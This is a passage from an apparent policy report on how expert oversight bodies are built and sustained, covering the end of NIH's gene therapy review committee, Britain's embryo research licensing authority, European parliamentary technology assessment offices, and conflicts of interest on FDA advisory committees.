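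The Institute also wanted the RAC to stop choosing its own cases, because choosing them made it a "self-perpetuating body". The NIH director would choose them in consultation with other regulators and the local committees. But the Institute wanted NIH to maintain a register of all trials, keep tracking side effects across them, and keep a public forum, perhaps one that also covered other new technologies.

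NIH narrowed the review in 2016 and proposed in August 2018 to end it. Mezher (2018) noted in *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* that the first three gene therapies had reached the American market the year before. NIH (2019) responded to 43 public comments in its final notice. It argued that researchers were reporting everything twice and that there was too little evidence to justify treating gene therapy differently from other clinical research. NIH went well beyond the Institute's advice by ending the register as well as the reviews and no longer updating the public database.

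One respondent suggested that the RAC's members might have reviewed more trials since 2016 if given the opportunity. A few others said that local biosafety committees lacked the expertise to work without the RAC. NIH replied that this argument undermined the authority of those committees. One supporter of the change, whose comment appears in NIH's published collection (2018), had chaired the biosafety committees of more than 300 institutions. The expertise evidently existed outside the RAC, but someone who chairs that many committees is providing a specialist service, which can hardly be called local review.

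### What became of the successor

NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), broadening its subject but weakening its position. The guidelines had required the RAC's involvement in certain decisions, whereas NExTRAC had only a charter, under which it considered questions "for which the NIH requests advice or guidance". Some respondents had warned in 2018 that a charter would protect the committee less well than the guidelines. NIH answered that agencies normally set out the work of such committees in charters.

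NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page lists four reports, none of them about a particular gene therapy trial. They cover the committee's working method (2020), genes engineered to spread through wild populations (2021), personal data in research (2023), and public involvement in clinical research (November 2025).

In May 2025 the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed members to say that the committee would close, according to a STAT article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Public Citizen found that the government's database recorded the closure in June as a cost-cutting measure. The charter puts the annual cost at about $420,000, including staff.

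On September 4, however, Bhattacharya signed a notice bringing the committee back. NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) states that the committee's work was in the public interest and announces a meeting for September 29. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) opens with recognition of the committee's accomplishments, and the members understood that this meeting would be their last. The most likely explanation is that the committee needed a current charter to meet and finish its last report.

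NExTRAC's new charter runs until September 2027, and the committee still has 14 listed members in late 2026, but it has published nothing since November 2025. NIH could call another meeting at any time, but until it does, the committee is a clear case of hollowing out.

NIH is meanwhile replacing the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft policy that would cover nearly all biological hazards in laboratories instead of only recombinant DNA. Compliance would still be a condition of funding, and voluntary for those without it. The draft assigns duties to institutions, their biosafety committees, individual researchers and NIH, but none to a national advisory committee. Institutions would have to post committee minutes and incident reports online, and a new national centre would analyse accidents and near misses. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final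 version in the autumn.

### A planned retirement or the loss of a public forum?

Many gene therapy researchers regard the end of the RAC's reviews as planned. In *The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done*, James Wilson calls the RAC essential to the field's development and says its reviews ended at the right time. Wilson attended many of its meetings, but he also led the Pennsylvania institute that ran Gelsinger's trial, so he is hardly a neutral judge of how much oversight the field needs.

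This view has better support than Wilson's word. The Institute of Medicine, which had no stake in gene therapy, found that reviewing individual trials no longer brought unique benefits except in special circumstances. The FDA can stop any trial, including the privately funded ones that were outside the RAC's authority. Britain had also handed most of its gene therapy committee's work to other reviewers. People in drug development, who benefited from the faster approvals, told the Institute that patients were no less safe.

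The timing of the 1996 proposal is harder to reconcile with a planned retirement. NIH called the field mature when no gene therapy was close to approval in the United States. Three years later, a death exposed serious failures in how researchers reported side effects. NIH's confidence was premature, and the RAC survived to help repair the damage only because the public objected to the proposal.

The people who regret the loss of a public forum have a stronger case about what happened after 2019. NIH promised that NExTRAC would continue the public discussion, but closed the committee within six years. The FDA can bring a question to its own advisory committees, which meet in public, but it does not have to. In June 2025 a patient died of liver failure in a trial of a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics. The company told the FDA that month, but the public learned of the death only in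 July. The RAC met quarterly, so it might not have revealed the death any sooner, but it would have given outside experts a place to discuss the cause and ask whether other trials carried the same risk.

On this evidence, NIH was right by 2019 to stop reviewing most trials one at a time, but it should have kept the register and the tracking of side effects, which took researchers little effort and would have shown whether the decision was working. The public forum had a separate function and justification, and it ended because of a later decision unrelated to how well anyone understood gene therapy.

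### Licensing fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in 1978, and a committee chaired by Mary Warnock began work there in 1982. Its members could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, and three of the sixteen opposed all research on embryos. The majority proposed allowing licensed research for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making unlicensed research a crime. The limit falls just before the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about 15 days. From around then, an embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also valued the limit because it was a number that anybody could check.

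Parliament came close to banning embryo research in 1985. Enoch Powell's bill won its first main vote that February by 238 to 66, and failed only because it ran out of time. The same year, the Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional college set up a voluntary licensing scheme, partly to show that scientists could accept limits. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue. Licensing probably helped to change the result, because it gave hesitant members an option between banning the research and simply trusting the scientists.

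The Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the new Authority. This applies regardless of who funds the work, so the gap in the American guidelines never arose. A research team has to show that its project serves one of the purposes in the Act and that it needs to use embryos. The Authority inspects clinics at least every two years and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. In March 2024 it suspended the licence of the Homerton Fertility Centre in London after a small number of frozen embryos were lost or damaged.

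Clinics pay the Authority a fee for each treatment cycle, and these fees provide most of its income. It therefore depends less on the annual budget than the Office of Technology Assessment did, although it needs the Treasury's approval to change the fees. Patients bear much of the cost. The Authority also rates treatment "add-ons", the extras that clinics sell alongside fertility treatment, and has told patients that there is little good evidence for most of them. This suggests that depending on fees from the clinics it inspects has not made it lenient towards them. It cannot ban clinics from selling most add-ons or control their prices, so it has to rely on advice here even though it is a licensing body.

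### New techniques and the limits of the Act

A regulator's legal power depends on the wording of its statute, which opponents can test in court. The Act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Cloning produces an embryo without fertilisation, and in November 2001 a High Court judge ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, which briefly left the Authority with no power over them. Parliament quickly passed a separate ban on cloning babies, and higher courts later decided that the Act did cover cloned embryos.

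The Authority also had to defend its permissions in court, which a committee that only advises would not have to do. In 2001 it agreed in principle that parents could select an embryo whose tissue matched a sick older child, who could then receive cells from the new baby. A campaigner, Josephine Quintavalle, argued that the Act did not allow this. She won in the High Court but lost on appeal, and the House of Lords ruled in the Authority's favour in 2005.

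Parliament and the Authority divided the decision on mitochondrial donation. The technique helps women who carry certain serious inherited diseases to have healthy children. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The child inherits a small amount of DNA from the donor, and a daughter can pass it on. The Act banned such changes, but a 2008 amendment let Parliament permit mitochondrial donation by regulation.

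Between 2011 and 2014 a panel of scientists convened by the Authority reviewed the evidence three times, and the Authority held a public consultation. The Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 to 128. The Authority waited for a fourth scientific review before it agreed to accept applications in December 2016, and it licensed a clinic in Newcastle the following March. The Authority must still approve each patient. It had approved 35 by July 2025, when the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children.

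That is a long wait for families who had no other way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents. The American system was no faster, because the RAC did not accept proposals for inheritable changes and Congress has barred the FDA from considering them since 2015. In 2016 a New York doctor announced the birth of a baby after mitochondrial donation. He had gone to Mexico for part of the procedure, much as the first gene therapist had gone to Italy and Israel in 1980.

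The 14-day rule has also lasted, though for decades scientists could not keep embryos alive long enough to reach the limit. Two teams came close in 2016. In 2024 the Authority backed an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament can make. The longer limit would let researchers study a stage at which many pregnancies fail.

### How the Authority survived the plan to break it up

In July 2010 a new coalition government announced that it would abolish the Authority to reduce the number of public bodies. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, would take over regulating the clinics, and a new agency would license research. A 2011 Act let ministers transfer the Authority's functions without passing another Act. Most respondents to a 2012 public consultation opposed the transfer, and in January 2013 the government dropped it and ordered a review of the Authority's efficiency. An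 earlier Labour government had planned to merge the Authority with the regulator of human tissue, but dropped the plan in 2007 after a parliamentary committee objected.

Robert Winston, one of Britain's best-known fertility doctors, attacked the Authority for years as bureaucratic. But abolishing it would have saved little money, because clinics paid most of its costs and another body would have had to take over its work.

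The law also gave even the Authority's critics a reason to be careful, because without the Authority no clinic could have held a licence and all of them would have had to stop treatment involving embryos. Ministers therefore never proposed to close it the way Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and had to find another body to take on each of its functions. When NIH ended the RAC's reviews, by contrast, researchers could carry on with less paperwork.

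| Power | Example | If the body objects | If the body closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | NExTRAC | NIH may ignore it | Research continues as before |
| Case review without a veto | RAC after 1996 | Other regulators may take account of it | Researchers face one review fewer |
| Licensing | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | The work is illegal | The work is illegal until another body can license it |

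One body's survival is limited evidence for founders of other bodies. British governments can usually pass the laws they want, and this one could have transferred the functions if it had cared more. Embryo research is also a small field that many people wanted strictly controlled. Licensing would protect a body less well in an industry rich enough to campaign to repeal the law.

### What a power to refuse costs

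Licensing suits activities that a law can define and inspectors can find. Embryos outside the human body are held in a limited number of clinics and laboratories, and a 14-day limit on keeping them is easy to check. Proposals to license AI models would need an equally clear definition of what requires a licence. Too narrow a definition misses new techniques, as briefly happened with cloning, while too broad a definition makes the licensing body spend its time on harmless cases.

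The Authority's sanctions are also blunt. Suspending a licence interrupts patients' treatment, so a regulator will hesitate to do it for a minor fault. In 2023 the Authority asked the government for a wider range of penalties, including fines. A founder who gives an oversight body a veto should also give it smaller penalties from the start.

A body that can refuse permission gets blamed for both its refusals and its approvals. This can make it cautious, because the harm from a bad approval is visible, while the people whom earlier approval of a treatment would have helped are hard to identify. An adviser can be bolder. The RAC's members could raise a speculative worry in public without having to decide whether it justified stopping the trial.

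### When cases should become rules

Case review makes most sense while nobody knows enough to write a good rule. After the first cases, reviewers learn less from each similar one, but the burden on the applicant stays the same. The RAC reached this point with many trials in the early 1990s, but NIH had no agreed method for deciding which ones did not need review.

Both countries have since found a better way, which is to end central review for one type of case at a time. British clinics may test embryos for a serious inherited disease only if the Authority has approved testing for that disease. Once it has, any clinic with the right licence can offer the test without asking again. The Authority has now approved testing for hundreds of conditions. NIH's draft policy would work similarly for dangerous microbes. NIH would have to approve the first request to handle one of the more dangerous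 agents under lighter precautions, according to its comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). It would then publish its decision, and local biosafety committees could approve later requests themselves. The committees could also let one or a few members approve low-risk work, which the current guidelines forbid.

This method needs a way to return a type of case to full review if, for example, a familiar treatment causes an unexpected death. Somebody has to notice the death first, and the register that NIH closed in 2019 could have served this purpose. A founder should therefore continue the reporting of cases long after ending their review, perhaps indefinitely.

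It is harder to say who should choose which cases to review. Reviewers are badly placed to do it because they tend to think their own work is necessary, as the Institute of Medicine suspected of the RAC. The Institute proposed letting the NIH director choose. But NIH funds gene therapy research and had already tried once to abolish the RAC, so it had its own reasons to want fewer reviews. Researchers also want fewer reviews, and a regulator such as the FDA may not want outsiders discussing its decisions.

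An outside panel with published criteria has the best record here. The 1995 panel and the Institute of Medicine both recommended fewer reviews while keeping public scrutiny, and NIH ran into trouble each time it went further than they advised. The founding document could require such a panel every five years or so, and require the agency to publish its reasons and invite comments before it ends a type of review. Public notice saved the RAC in 1996. In 2019 it did not save case review but did force NIH to answer its critics in writing, which the emails of May 2025 did not do.

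Some limits are moral choices that more experience with the technique does not settle. Scientists can say whether they would learn something new from a 28-day-old embryo, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should grow one. In Britain the Authority advises on such limits and Parliament votes on them. This process is slow, and the members who voted for mitochondrial donation in 2015, rather than the Authority, took responsibility for allowing it.

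## Giving the body a legal basis and a budget

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority survived partly because an Act of Parliament made its licences indispensable, but a founding law does not always protect an expert body. The technology assessment offices of European parliaments are a good test because they do similar work for similar clients under very different legal arrangements. The Danish and Flemish offices both had founding laws, and both closed in 2012. The British and German offices have never had an Act of their own and are still operating.

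### Denmark: a statute and a shrinking audience

Denmark's parliament set up a temporary Board of Technology in 1986 and replaced it in 1995 with a permanent one under its own Act. The board had to inform the public as well as parliament, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a set of profiles from the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices. The board became known abroad for consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and then writes its own conclusions.

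Parliament paid for the board but did not choose its subjects. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) describes how anyone could suggest a topic through the website. The board's governors picked four to seven of the 50 to 200 suggestions each year, based partly on whether there was a problem to solve and somebody who needed the answer. Of the 8 to 12 projects the board started each year, four or five came from its own work plan, and outside clients paid for the rest.

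In autumn 2011 a new centre-left government proposed to close the board as part of the 2012 budget. The heads of its sister offices protested in an open letter to the Danish parliament, pointing out that the board was leading a €5.4 million European project to help other countries set up parliamentary technology assessment (EPTA, 2011). The board still ceased to exist as a public institution on 20 June 2012.

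The board's own explanation was "block politics". Danish parties had hardened into left and right blocs that had less use for an assessment both could accept, and requests for parliamentary hearings fell sharply over the last five years. But the board had also chosen to seek other audiences. Its director, Lars Klüver, told interviewers, "We don't always see parliament as the most important actor", and he thought this a good thing. Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues, in *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, also cite the view that Danes had come to take public debate about science for granted and that many did not know the board existed. All three accounts are consistent with the board having many audiences but none that would defend its grant.

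The board's work moved into a foundation that depends on commissions from municipalities, regions, government agencies and EU institutions. The foundation initially expected to turn over about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year. It planned rules to prevent paying clients from influencing the findings. It also expected to do more work for decision-makers outside the Danish parliament and on problems in which technology played a smaller part. The board's methods remained in use after it closed, but parliament went from being its main client to being one of many possible customers of the foundation.

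### Flanders: "what can be done better elsewhere"

The parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, founded its technology assessment institute by decree in 2000. Members of parliament and outside experts sat on its board, and parliament funded the institute from its own budget. The institute, later called the Institute Society and Technology, advised members and ran public debates and citizen workshops.

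In November 2010 the Bureau, the committee that manages the parliament, asked a working group from all the democratic parties to review three of the institutes attached to it. The Green member left the group in May 2011, complaining that it was prejudiced and had settled on closure too quickly. On 24 October 2011 the Bureau decided to close the technology institute at the end of 2012, and less than four weeks after that decision the institute's director signed the letter defending the Danish board.

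According to EPTA, the official reason was that parliament should not finance research and that "what can be done better elsewhere should be done there". This reason is respectable but incomplete, since the Flemish Peace Institute, which also does research for parliament, survived the same review. Delvenne and colleagues draw attention to the closed institute's political origins. Trade unions and socialists had demanded technology assessment in the 1980s as a counterweight to a government campaign for high-tech industry, and the green and socialist parties later pushed for the parliamentary institute. Delvenne and colleagues leave open whether these origins explain the closure. In Denmark the closure came from the left, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

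Parliament had planned to replace the institute's advice with a committee of members and scientists, but soon dropped the plan. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research to VITO, a large technological research institute, with a significant part of the budget and an offer of jobs for the staff. The research continued there for the government, but parliament no longer had the institute to advise it.

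### Britain: from a £100 cheque to a permanent office

In the 1980s a group of British members of parliament wanted an office like the American Office of Technology Assessment. Senior civil servants warned Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, that it would acquire "its own political imperatives". Thatcher liked the idea but refused to pay for it. Ledgerwood, in *‘Armed with the necessary background of knowledge’*, quotes one member recalling that she wrote a personal cheque for £100 and told the group to raise the rest.

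The founders of the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) set up a charity in 1988 and collected promises of £18,700 a year. One member offered £20, the Royal Society £2,000, and the chemical company ICI and the oil company Esso £5,000 each. Two companies with an obvious interest in technology policy had therefore promised more than half of the money. POST opened in 1989 and worked at first from the Royal Academy of Engineering.

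The chairman, Ian Lloyd, then asked Parliament to take over the funding. A survey of members was mostly favourable, though some thought the office duplicated the work of the House of Commons Library. Parliament began funding the office in April 1993, subject to review. The Commons debated the office's future in November 2000, and its funding became permanent in 2001. By then members had been using its work for more than a decade, so they were judging it from experience.

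POST stayed small. In 2012 it had six specialists, a director and two assistants, and its direct costs were about £500,000 a year. Research councils, charities and universities paid for another five or six doctoral and postdoctoral fellows at a time. Its main product was a four-page briefing, because members do not have time for anything longer. EPTA reports a 2009 survey in which over 80% of parliamentarians had used these briefings more than once in the past year. The sample was only 50, but the Office of Technology Assessment probably could not have matched that rate of use in Congress.

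In 2012 a board of fourteen parliamentarians and four scientists decided everything POST did. The board now "offers advice" on topics, according to POST's *About our board*, and also includes senior parliamentary officials. POST has become more like an ordinary department of Parliament, which makes it harder to abolish but gives the politicians on the board less reason to think of it as theirs.

### Germany and the Netherlands: offices that somebody else runs

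The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, agreed in 1989 to set up its technology assessment office. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the office under a contract that the Bundestag has renewed every five years, and the Bundestag does not employ the staff. The office's legal basis is a provision in the Bundestag's rules of procedure, under which the parliament's research committee commissions the studies.

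Ganzevles and van Est list a "consensus principle" among the reasons for the office's success. The parties on the committee agree on the subjects together, and a member from each party follows the work. When the office studied what a long power cut would do to the country, for example, the staff discussed their draft with these members before the committee presented it in public. A party that helped choose a study will find it harder to call the result partisan, but any party can also keep an awkward subject off the list.

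The contract also lets an unhappy parliament hire a different institute, which is a milder step than closure. The Karlsruhe researchers have other work and would not all lose their jobs if they lost the contract. But they do want it renewed, which could make them cautious in the last year or two of a term.

The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, which dates from 1986, works under a ministerial decree, without a statute or a cross-party board. The education ministry pays for it, the national academy of sciences houses it, and its own board sets the programme. In 2004 it added a department that studies the Dutch research system, which gave the ministry another reason to value it.

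### What separates the survivors from the closures

| Body | Legal basis | Main source of money | Who chose the topics | Parties on the board | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Board of Technology | Act of 1995 | State grant, plus project clients | Its governors | No, mainly organisations and experts | Abolished in 2012; now a foundation living on projects |
| Flemish Institute Society and Technology | Decree of 2000 | Parliament | Its board | Yes, with outside experts | Closed in 2012; research moved to VITO |
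| British POST | Decisions of both Houses | Parliament, plus sponsors of fellows | Its board, which now only advises | Yes, with outside experts | Still working |
| German office | Rules of procedure and a contract | Parliament | Research committee | No board; all parties on the committee | Still working |
| Dutch Rathenau Institute | Ministerial decree | Education ministry | Its board | No | Still working |

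Among these bodies, those with a statutory basis fared worse. Both of the closed bodies had one, as did the Office of Technology Assessment. When a body only advises, its statute gives nobody else a reason to keep it, so a legislature can repeal the law or leave the body unfunded.

The number of funders does not separate the groups either. The Danish board closed despite having many paying clients, and a single parliament has funded the German office since it opened. The Flemish institute closed despite having a cross-party board. Changing times are also a weak explanation. In *A Cross-European comparative analysis of barriers and opportunities for establishing Technology Assessment*, Hennen and Nierling (2013) argue that the lively public disputes over technology that led to the first offices had given way to a concern with economic growth. They were writing about countries without an office,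 but the same change affected all five bodies compared here.

Two features fit these cases better. In Britain and Germany, the members of parliament who might one day vote on the office's budget regularly use its work or help to commission it. The Danish board had lost much of that demand from members. The Rathenau Institute is a partial exception, since it chooses its own subjects.

The other feature is that all three survivors sit inside a larger organisation that would exist without them. The Danish board stood alone, and the Flemish institute, though attached to parliament, was distinct enough for a working group to review and close it separately. Placement also affects how visible the cost is, which matters because someone looking for a symbolic saving needs a figure to announce. EPTA found it difficult to give a total budget for POST because Parliament provides the offices, computers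 and training centrally.

Five cases are too few to prove either point, and neither the British nor the German office seems to have faced a determined attempt to close it. The United States is a harder test of placement because the host itself is under attack there.

### Inside a larger agency: the GAO unit

After 1995, some members of Congress tried to rebuild technology assessment inside an existing agency. The Librarian of Congress rejected a plan to put it in the Congressional Research Service, and GAO, an auditing agency, started a pilot in 2002. Outside evaluators said GAO "did a very good job" on its first report, about biometrics for border security, but worried about combining "two necessarily different cultures". Auditors check what an agency has already done, while technology assessors have to look ahead with much weaker evidence.

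In 2004 Rush Holt and Amo Houghton, who had led the 1995 attempt to save the Office of Technology Assessment, introduced a bill to create a centre within GAO with its own budget line and congressional board, but the bill failed. In 2019 GAO formed a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team on instructions from Senate appropriators. Two years later, the team had more than 100 expert staff.

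*Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*, a set of letters published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, contains two criticisms of the team. Zach Graves, then at a technology policy group called the Lincoln Network, wrote that the team had no budget line or hiring powers of its own and had to work within a risk-averse bureaucracy. He still thought GAO had overcome the biggest obstacle by finding the money, and he wanted to improve the team. Richard Sclove objected that GAO would avoid social and ethical questions because they could damage its reputation for impartiality. If he is right, GAO's reputation protects the team but also limits what it can study.

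Congress cannot easily single out a unit inside GAO that has no budget line of its own, but cuts to GAO still affect it. MeriTalk reported that GAO asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026, partly to do more on science and technology. The House tried and failed to cut GAO's funding nearly in half, and GAO received roughly $812 million, about the same as the year before. For fiscal 2027, the House committee proposed a 25% cut, while the Senate's November 2026 draft offers the $860 million GAO requested. Even with that amount, GAO expects to have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024.

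In *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, Heller (2026) traces the dispute, which has little to do with technology, to GAO's findings that the White House broke budget laws. The House bill would also have stopped GAO from suing over money that the President refuses to spend, unless Congress specifically authorised the lawsuit.

GAO's leadership is in dispute too. It has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025. In November 2026 President Trump chose Eric Ueland, the deputy director of the White House budget office, which is GAO's main opponent in the dispute over spending. *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026) quotes a Senate committee aide who said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process for helping to choose the head. Ueland responded to such doubts by saying "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse,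 2026). The head serves a 15-year term, which protects an independent head from pressure but would also protect a partisan one.

A founder should therefore consider a host's enemies as well as its size. An auditor makes enemies by doing its job. A parliamentary library or a national academy makes fewer, which may be one reason why POST and the Rathenau Institute have faced less conflict.

### Attempts to revive the old office

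Because the 1972 Act is still in force, Congress could reopen the Office of Technology Assessment just by funding it. House Democrats proposed $6 million in 2019 (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*), but the office stayed closed. Several bills to re-create it also failed.

The latest bill, from four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte, dates from October 29, 2026. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks. Will (2026) notes in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the bill specifies no funding, and that scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry might staff the office for up to a year each.

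The two-week limit is a response to the old office's narrow base, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) also blames for its closure. One-year appointments could make it harder to win regular users, because members tend to return to people they know, and those people would keep leaving.

In November a coalition of think tanks and researchers from left and right asked congressional leaders to provide $20 million to restart the old office immediately and to update its law at the same time. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) compares this with the $48 million, in today's money, that the office received in its last full year. The first signatory is Graves, who in 2021 wanted to build on GAO's team, but the letter says the "culture, focus, and mission" of GAO and the Congressional Research Service will prevent them from filling the gap.

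It makes sense to seek funding first, since the appropriations bill has to pass in some form and a separate bill may never get a vote. But an office revived through a line in a single year's budget can be eliminated the same way. It would need to win over members of both parties quickly, with less than half of the old office's budget.

### What each source of money exposes a body to

An annual appropriation lets whoever holds the majority that year end a body's funding. This has a democratic justification, because elected members can stop paying for advice they do not use. But they may make the decision while their attention is on something else, as happened in the Danish budget and in Congress in 1995. Under a five-year contract like the German one, members can still end the funding, but they decide at a date known in advance.

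When a regulator charges fees, as the British fertility authority does, its income rises and falls with the industry's, and it can be suspected of going easy on those who pay. An advisory body can seldom rely on fees, because nobody is required to buy its advice.

When a body depends on project income, its customers influence which questions it studies. The Danish foundation can keep customers from influencing its answers, but it cannot study a subject for long if no one will pay. Such a body is most likely to drop subjects that trouble every potential customer, which are often the subjects a parliament needs an independent body to study.

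An endowment removes the annual funding decision, but it has to be very large. At a payout of 4% a year, the Danish foundation would have needed about €30 million to cover its expected turnover. The Office of Technology Assessment, which spent $48 million a year, would have needed $1.2 billion. An endowed body can also continue for decades after people have stopped reading its reports, because nobody has to decide whether it is still worth funding.

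Several donors can share the cost, as they did in POST's early years. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has worked this way for much longer. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity with an endowment, set it up in 1991, when Britain had no national bioethics committee. From 1994 the foundation shared the cost with Wellcome, a medical research charity, and the Medical Research Council, a public body. If one funder withdrew, the council would suffer but wouldn't necessarily close. A weakness of the arrangement is that two of the three funders pay for the kind of research the council judges.

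The council has no legal power, and no minister or parliament has to listen to it. In 2012 it concluded that mitochondrial donation would be ethical if it proved safe and effective, three years before Parliament allowed the technique. Its report may have reassured some members of Parliament, but the fertility authority was advising on the same question, so nobody can say how much difference the council made. The government provides the council with neither a grant nor a charter, so it cannot withdraw them if it dislikes the council's findings, but it can ignore those findings without consequence.

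That independence suits a body whose main audience is the public. A body that needs a government's attention or access to a company's secrets will usually have to accept some public money and the risk that comes with it. The European cases suggest that such a body should negotiate for a secure host and a funding term longer than one parliament before putting much effort into a statute. A statute is worth the effort when it gives the body a task that other people legally need it to perform.

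## Choosing members and managing conflicts of interest

An oversight body needs members who understand the technology, but many of the people who know it best have worked for the companies that sell it. The richest evidence on these conflicts of interest comes from the advisory committees of the FDA, the US drug regulator. Their members vote in public on individual drugs, so researchers can compare each vote with the member's declared financial ties and with what the agency did next.

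### How an FDA advisory committee works

The FDA has about 30 such committees. The two that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative, and may also have a non-voting industry representative, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The agency usually asks the public for nominations and appoints members for up to four years. The health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly.

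The FDA can add temporary members with special knowledge for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that they made up half of the voting members at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021. Officials could use these appointments to pack a committee, but there is no clear sign that they did. Temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's eventual decision in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

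Before a meeting, members declare their own and their close family's investments, grants, consulting work and other links to its subject. FDA staff do not check these declarations against other sources. Members with a financial conflict must recuse themselves unless the FDA grants a waiver because it needs their expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. The agency publishes each waiver and the reasons for it before the meeting. It can also authorise someone to take part despite an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with a person who has a stake in the outcome, but it does not publish those authorisations.

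In January 2025, a committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA granted a waiver, partly because the stock was worth less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

The FDA writes the questions, often asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The committee votes after hearing from the company, the agency's own reviewers and the public. The vote is only advice, because the law makes the agency responsible for approving drugs, and officials may receive new evidence afterward. The committee supported the slipped-disc injection but the FDA rejected it, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

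### Whether money changes votes

The most useful study of members' ties is *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), which analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separates members whose only tie is to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members with ties to several firms. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The last column of the table converts them into percentages for a hypothetical question on which 60% of members without ties vote for the sponsor.

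| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

The data do not quite show that ties to several firms cancel out. Working back from the p-value suggests that the true ratio for members with several ties could be between about 0.8 and 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor. The figure for advisory boards is also very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15, although even 1.6 is a noticeable effect.

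Correlations like these cannot show that the money caused the votes, because a doctor who already thinks a drug is promising is more likely to join its maker's advisory board. Such a doctor may also know the drug better than the rest of the committee, which is why *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) tries to estimate members' skill and bias separately. A vote for the sponsor may also be correct, so to find out whether ties make the advice worse, researchers would have to compare votes with how the drugs later performed. And since the FDA had already screened these members, the study provides little evidence about people with the largest conflicts.

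A bias in individual votes may also leave the committee's majority unchanged. A 2006 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that removing the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any meeting it covered. Peter Lurie, who co-wrote the study, later called the link between ties and votes "small" in testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports that four in five consulting agreements were worth $10,000 or less. It also quotes an economist who thought the study showed doctors putting their reputations ahead of their finances. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes later research with a similar conclusion.

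Financial ties probably correlate with a moderate bias in some members' votes but rarely change the outcome. This is reassuring about the votes, but members also influence each other in discussion, which vote counts can't measure.

The FDA has paid less attention to conflicts of interest among members who are not scientists. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covered 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor itself. The section for reporting such links takes up about 2% of the disclosure form. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

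### How often the FDA follows the advice

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' recommendations. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The agency went against 22% of the recommendations, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee, according to a summary by RAPS, a professional society for drug regulation specialists.

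Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, seem to contradict this. They found disagreement in only 12% of 298 cases from 2010 to 2021, and when the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it was usually the more lenient of the two. The length of follow-up explains most of the contradiction. A year after the votes, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 new drugs that committees supported, and had approved 8 of the 66 that they opposed. By November 2022, only 5 of the supported drugs remained unapproved, while 20 of the opposed drugs had reached the market. Approvals after a negative vote typically came about two years later, sometimes with new evidence, and the FDA rarely asked the committee again.

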